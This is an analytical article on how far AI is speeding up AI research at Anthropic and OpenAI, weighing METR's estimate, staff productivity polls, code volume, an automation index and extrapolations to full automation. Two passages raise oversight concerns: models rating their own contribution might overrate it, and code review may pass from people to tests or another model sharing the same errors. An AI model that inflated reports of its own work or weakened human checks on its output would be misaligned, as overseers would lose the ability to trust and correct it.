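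The estimate depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic published an earlier calculation alongside its Haiku 5.5 model. That calculation lacked some of the newest models and gave about 1.7.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference may be because the figures for Anthropic's older models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

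The ratio of a company's current rate of progress to its earlier rate can be high because the earlier period was unusually slow. If a company gains 20 points a year now and gained 10.5 a year before, the ratio is 1.9. If its normal rate was 14, the ratio to that rate is only 1.4. METR lists a slow early period among the reasons its estimate might be too high. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, and improvement loops work best on those tasks. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated gains in real use.

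### How much of it came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI would have contributed 0.72, and the rate without it would have been about 1.18.

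Anthropic's staff told METR that most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, who ran the research and got more done with its help. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR saw no evidence that significant bottlenecks would block further progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data arrived. The published finding covers algorithmic progress, computing for training and experiments, and data. It doesn't mention human attention, so it doesn't show whether researchers' time would become the limit if everything else kept growing.

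### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report that AI much more than doubles their output. The Decoder describes a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, whose median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model quadrupled their output. In informal Slack polls that October, users of the strongest internal model estimated a multiplier of around 12, about twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

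Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

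People are bad at judging their own speed with AI. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet believed it had made them faster. In a February update, METR (2026) judged that programmers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI by then, but it couldn't say how much, partly because lower pay had changed who took part.

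"Four times as productive" also needs a definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one. AI gives a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its present AI tools and having no AI but with every technical employee working four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Redwood's author thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's systems were that useful.

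Even a true twelvefold gain would be compatible with a doubling of the company's progress, because research also needs computing. In METR's forecasting model from earlier in 2026, research output rises with labour to the power $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.25,

$$12^{0.25} \approx 1.9$$

and if it is 0.5, the same gain in labour multiplies research output by about 3.5. So a large disagreement about individual productivity can shrink to a small one about the pace of research, or remain fairly large, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. The close match with 1.9 is a coincidence of the chosen exponent, and AECI scores also grow for reasons other than research output.

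### Eight times as much code

The amount of code that Anthropic's staff add to its software is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

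Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, asked what the figure implies for research. Assuming that each line was as useful as before, he found that each researcher's output more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree.

A simple example shows where such a number comes from. Suppose writing code counts for a third of a researcher's work, and human and AI work combine as in the $\sigma = 1$ formula. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of $8^{1/3} = 2$. If half of that code is padding, useful code rises only fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. The estimate therefore depends on code quality, but the gain would disappear entirely only if at least seven-eighths of the code were padding.

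### Where the engineers' time went

Engineers who no longer write code now direct the agents and review their output. One employee told Anthropic that they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

Reviewing code could easily have taken up all the time engineers used to spend typing it. Suppose an engineer once spent five hours of a 40-hour week reading other people's code. If the amount of code per engineer rises eightfold and careful reading takes as long per line as before, review now fills all 40 hours. An engineer who used to spend more than five hours on review couldn't keep up.

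Since Anthropic's engineers evidently do keep up, at least one thing must have changed. They may read faster because an AI summary tells them where to look, skip code that automatic tests cover, or let another model do part of the review. They may also have spent less time on review to begin with. Engineers who read faster still provide a human check on the loop, but those who skip most of the code leave that check to the tests or to another model, which may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the code.

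Human time is also getting harder to measure. METR explained in its February update that its records of time per task were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. If someone supervises four agents for an hour and each finishes a task, each task took an average of 15 minutes of human time. A log that times each task from start to finish would show an hour for each, or four hours in total. Such a log overstates the human share, and the error grows as people supervise more agents.

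### Hours per result and total hours

Faster progress doesn't by itself mean that each result needs fewer human hours. A company that doubled its research staff might also double its pace, with AI contributing nothing. The hours per unit of progress, $h$, depend on both:

$$\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\text{growth in total research hours}}{\text{growth in the rate of progress}}$$

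The table gives this ratio for invented rates of staff growth and three values from METR's range. A ratio below 1 means each AECI point took less human time than before.

| Research hours | Progress 1.3 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 times as many | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 2 times as many | 1.54 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| 3 times as many | 2.31 | 1.58 | 1.00 |

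If Anthropic's research staff doubled between the two periods, the hours per point barely changed at METR's central estimate. AI could still have been very valuable, because later points may be harder to gain, and without AI the company might have needed far more people to keep its old pace. METR had the headcount data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which is some evidence that hiring wasn't the main cause.

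Laboratory headcounts leave out the experts whom AI companies pay through firms such as Mercor, even though these experts' hours are also human input to AI improvement loops. A laboratory could therefore use fewer researcher hours per result while the total human time behind each result stayed level or rose.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic also tries to measure directly how much of its research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index, introduced in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, sorts research work into levels of automation. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise. The share of Anthropic's AI research at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

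People still supervise each project that Claude "leads," so they would be spending time on all of them even if the share reached 100%. The index doesn't measure how much time they spend.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which invites the worry that they overrate their own contribution. Suppose Claude really led 20% of the work, and the rater recognised 90% of those cases but also wrongly gave Claude the lead in 10% of the others. The index would read

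$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

A constant bias can't have produced the rise, however. In February, when Claude led almost nothing, a rater with that error rate would have reported about 10%, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. The bias could have grown, either because Anthropic changed the rater or because, by August, more of the work was close to the line between helping and leading. Human experts could check this by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

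The index also fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about assistance. If 26% of the original working time had vanished and the rest had stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of $1/0.74$, or 1.35. But AI's share of the measured acceleration implies a speed-up of about 1.6 (1.9 divided by the 1.18 expected without AI). On these rough figures, the work that people still led must also have become faster.

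### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached a milestone it had set for itself, an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured this itself. Its post *Research acceleration* states that people still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

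Help Net Security's report on the announcement adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The total human time depends on how long each intervention took. For example, if a task would take a person six hours and 60% of such tasks need help, ten-minute interventions would average six minutes of human time per task, or one-sixtieth of the original work. Two-hour interventions would average 72 minutes, or one-fifth. Work of this kind could then go up to 60 times as fast in the first case, but only up to five times as fast in the second.

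The figure also covers only tasks that succeeded, so it leaves out any time people spent trying to rescue a task before giving up.

### Work between the tasks

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people still do the work that falls between tasks that can be specified. An agent can run an experiment once somebody has described it. Afterwards, somebody has to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, whether to continue, and what to ask for next. These decisions can take a few minutes and leave no trace in a log, so a measure that rates recorded work can easily miss them.

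METR's findings are consistent with this. The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Dean Ball suspects that human researchers do much of the specifying. OpenAI likewise assumes a well-defined task in its definition of an intern. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but failed at deciding what to keep.

But decisions that people make between tasks can become part of the tasks as agents take on longer ones. If people divide a 40-hour project into ten four-hour tasks, they have nine decisions to make between tasks. If an agent can take on 20 hours at a time, they have one, and the agent makes the other eight. If it makes them well, people lose that part of the work without anyone having automated it separately. As time horizons grow, Narayanan's argument therefore holds only if the remaining decisions are unusually hard for AI, as well as hard to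 write down.

Human interventions at OpenAI could be a sign that agents still need people for some decisions. A task of four to eight hours involves many such decisions, and more than half of the successful tasks of that length still needed a person to intervene. Measuring this rate again at two later dates would be more informative than the current figure alone, because a falling rate on tasks of the same length would mean that agents were learning to make these decisions themselves.

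### Extrapolating to full automation

Others look at the same records and expect people to drop out of AI research soon. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with automation plausibly almost complete by the end of that year.

The two published values of the index, taken as 1% in February and 26% in August, are consistent with very different futures. Each curve below passes through both values.

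| Shape of the curve | Claude leads 50% | Leads 90% | Leads 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | October 2026 | January 2027 | May 2027 |
| S-curve that levels off at 60% | November 2026 | Never | Never |

Todd's dates are well within this range. But the two S-curves are almost the same for most of 2026, even though on one of them people lead 40% of the research indefinitely. No one could tell which curve the index is following until it slows down or passes 60%.

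Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled speed doesn't have to compound. If Anthropic simply continues at its new pace, each year will bring as much progress as two years did before. If instead the speed doubles again each time Anthropic makes that much progress, the next doubling will take 12 months, the one after that six, and then three. METR's estimate is a single ratio between two periods, so it is consistent with both scenarios. Hints that some growth rates have risen further slightly favour compounding, but the evidence for them is mostly redacted.

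METR's result surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports that Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress that is plausibly caused by AI and twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's estimate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, is too uncertain to settle whether Cotra or Anthropic is right. A company could also cross the threshold while people still direct every project.

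### Who sets the agenda

A review by the research organisation RAND found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. Laboratories don't disclose everything, and METR has seen documents on autonomous research that aren't public. Still, RAND's finding is consistent with METR's interviews and with OpenAI's description of its intern.

These records can't show whether people keep this role because AI would choose badly or because companies prefer to keep control.

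A laboratory could test whether AI research needs people to set its direction by giving two teams the same computing budget and letting an AI system direct one of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a small version of this test by letting some agents choose their own starting ideas, but people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. In a larger test, the AI system would have to choose those too, and the laboratory would have to wait long enough to see which team's work proved useful.
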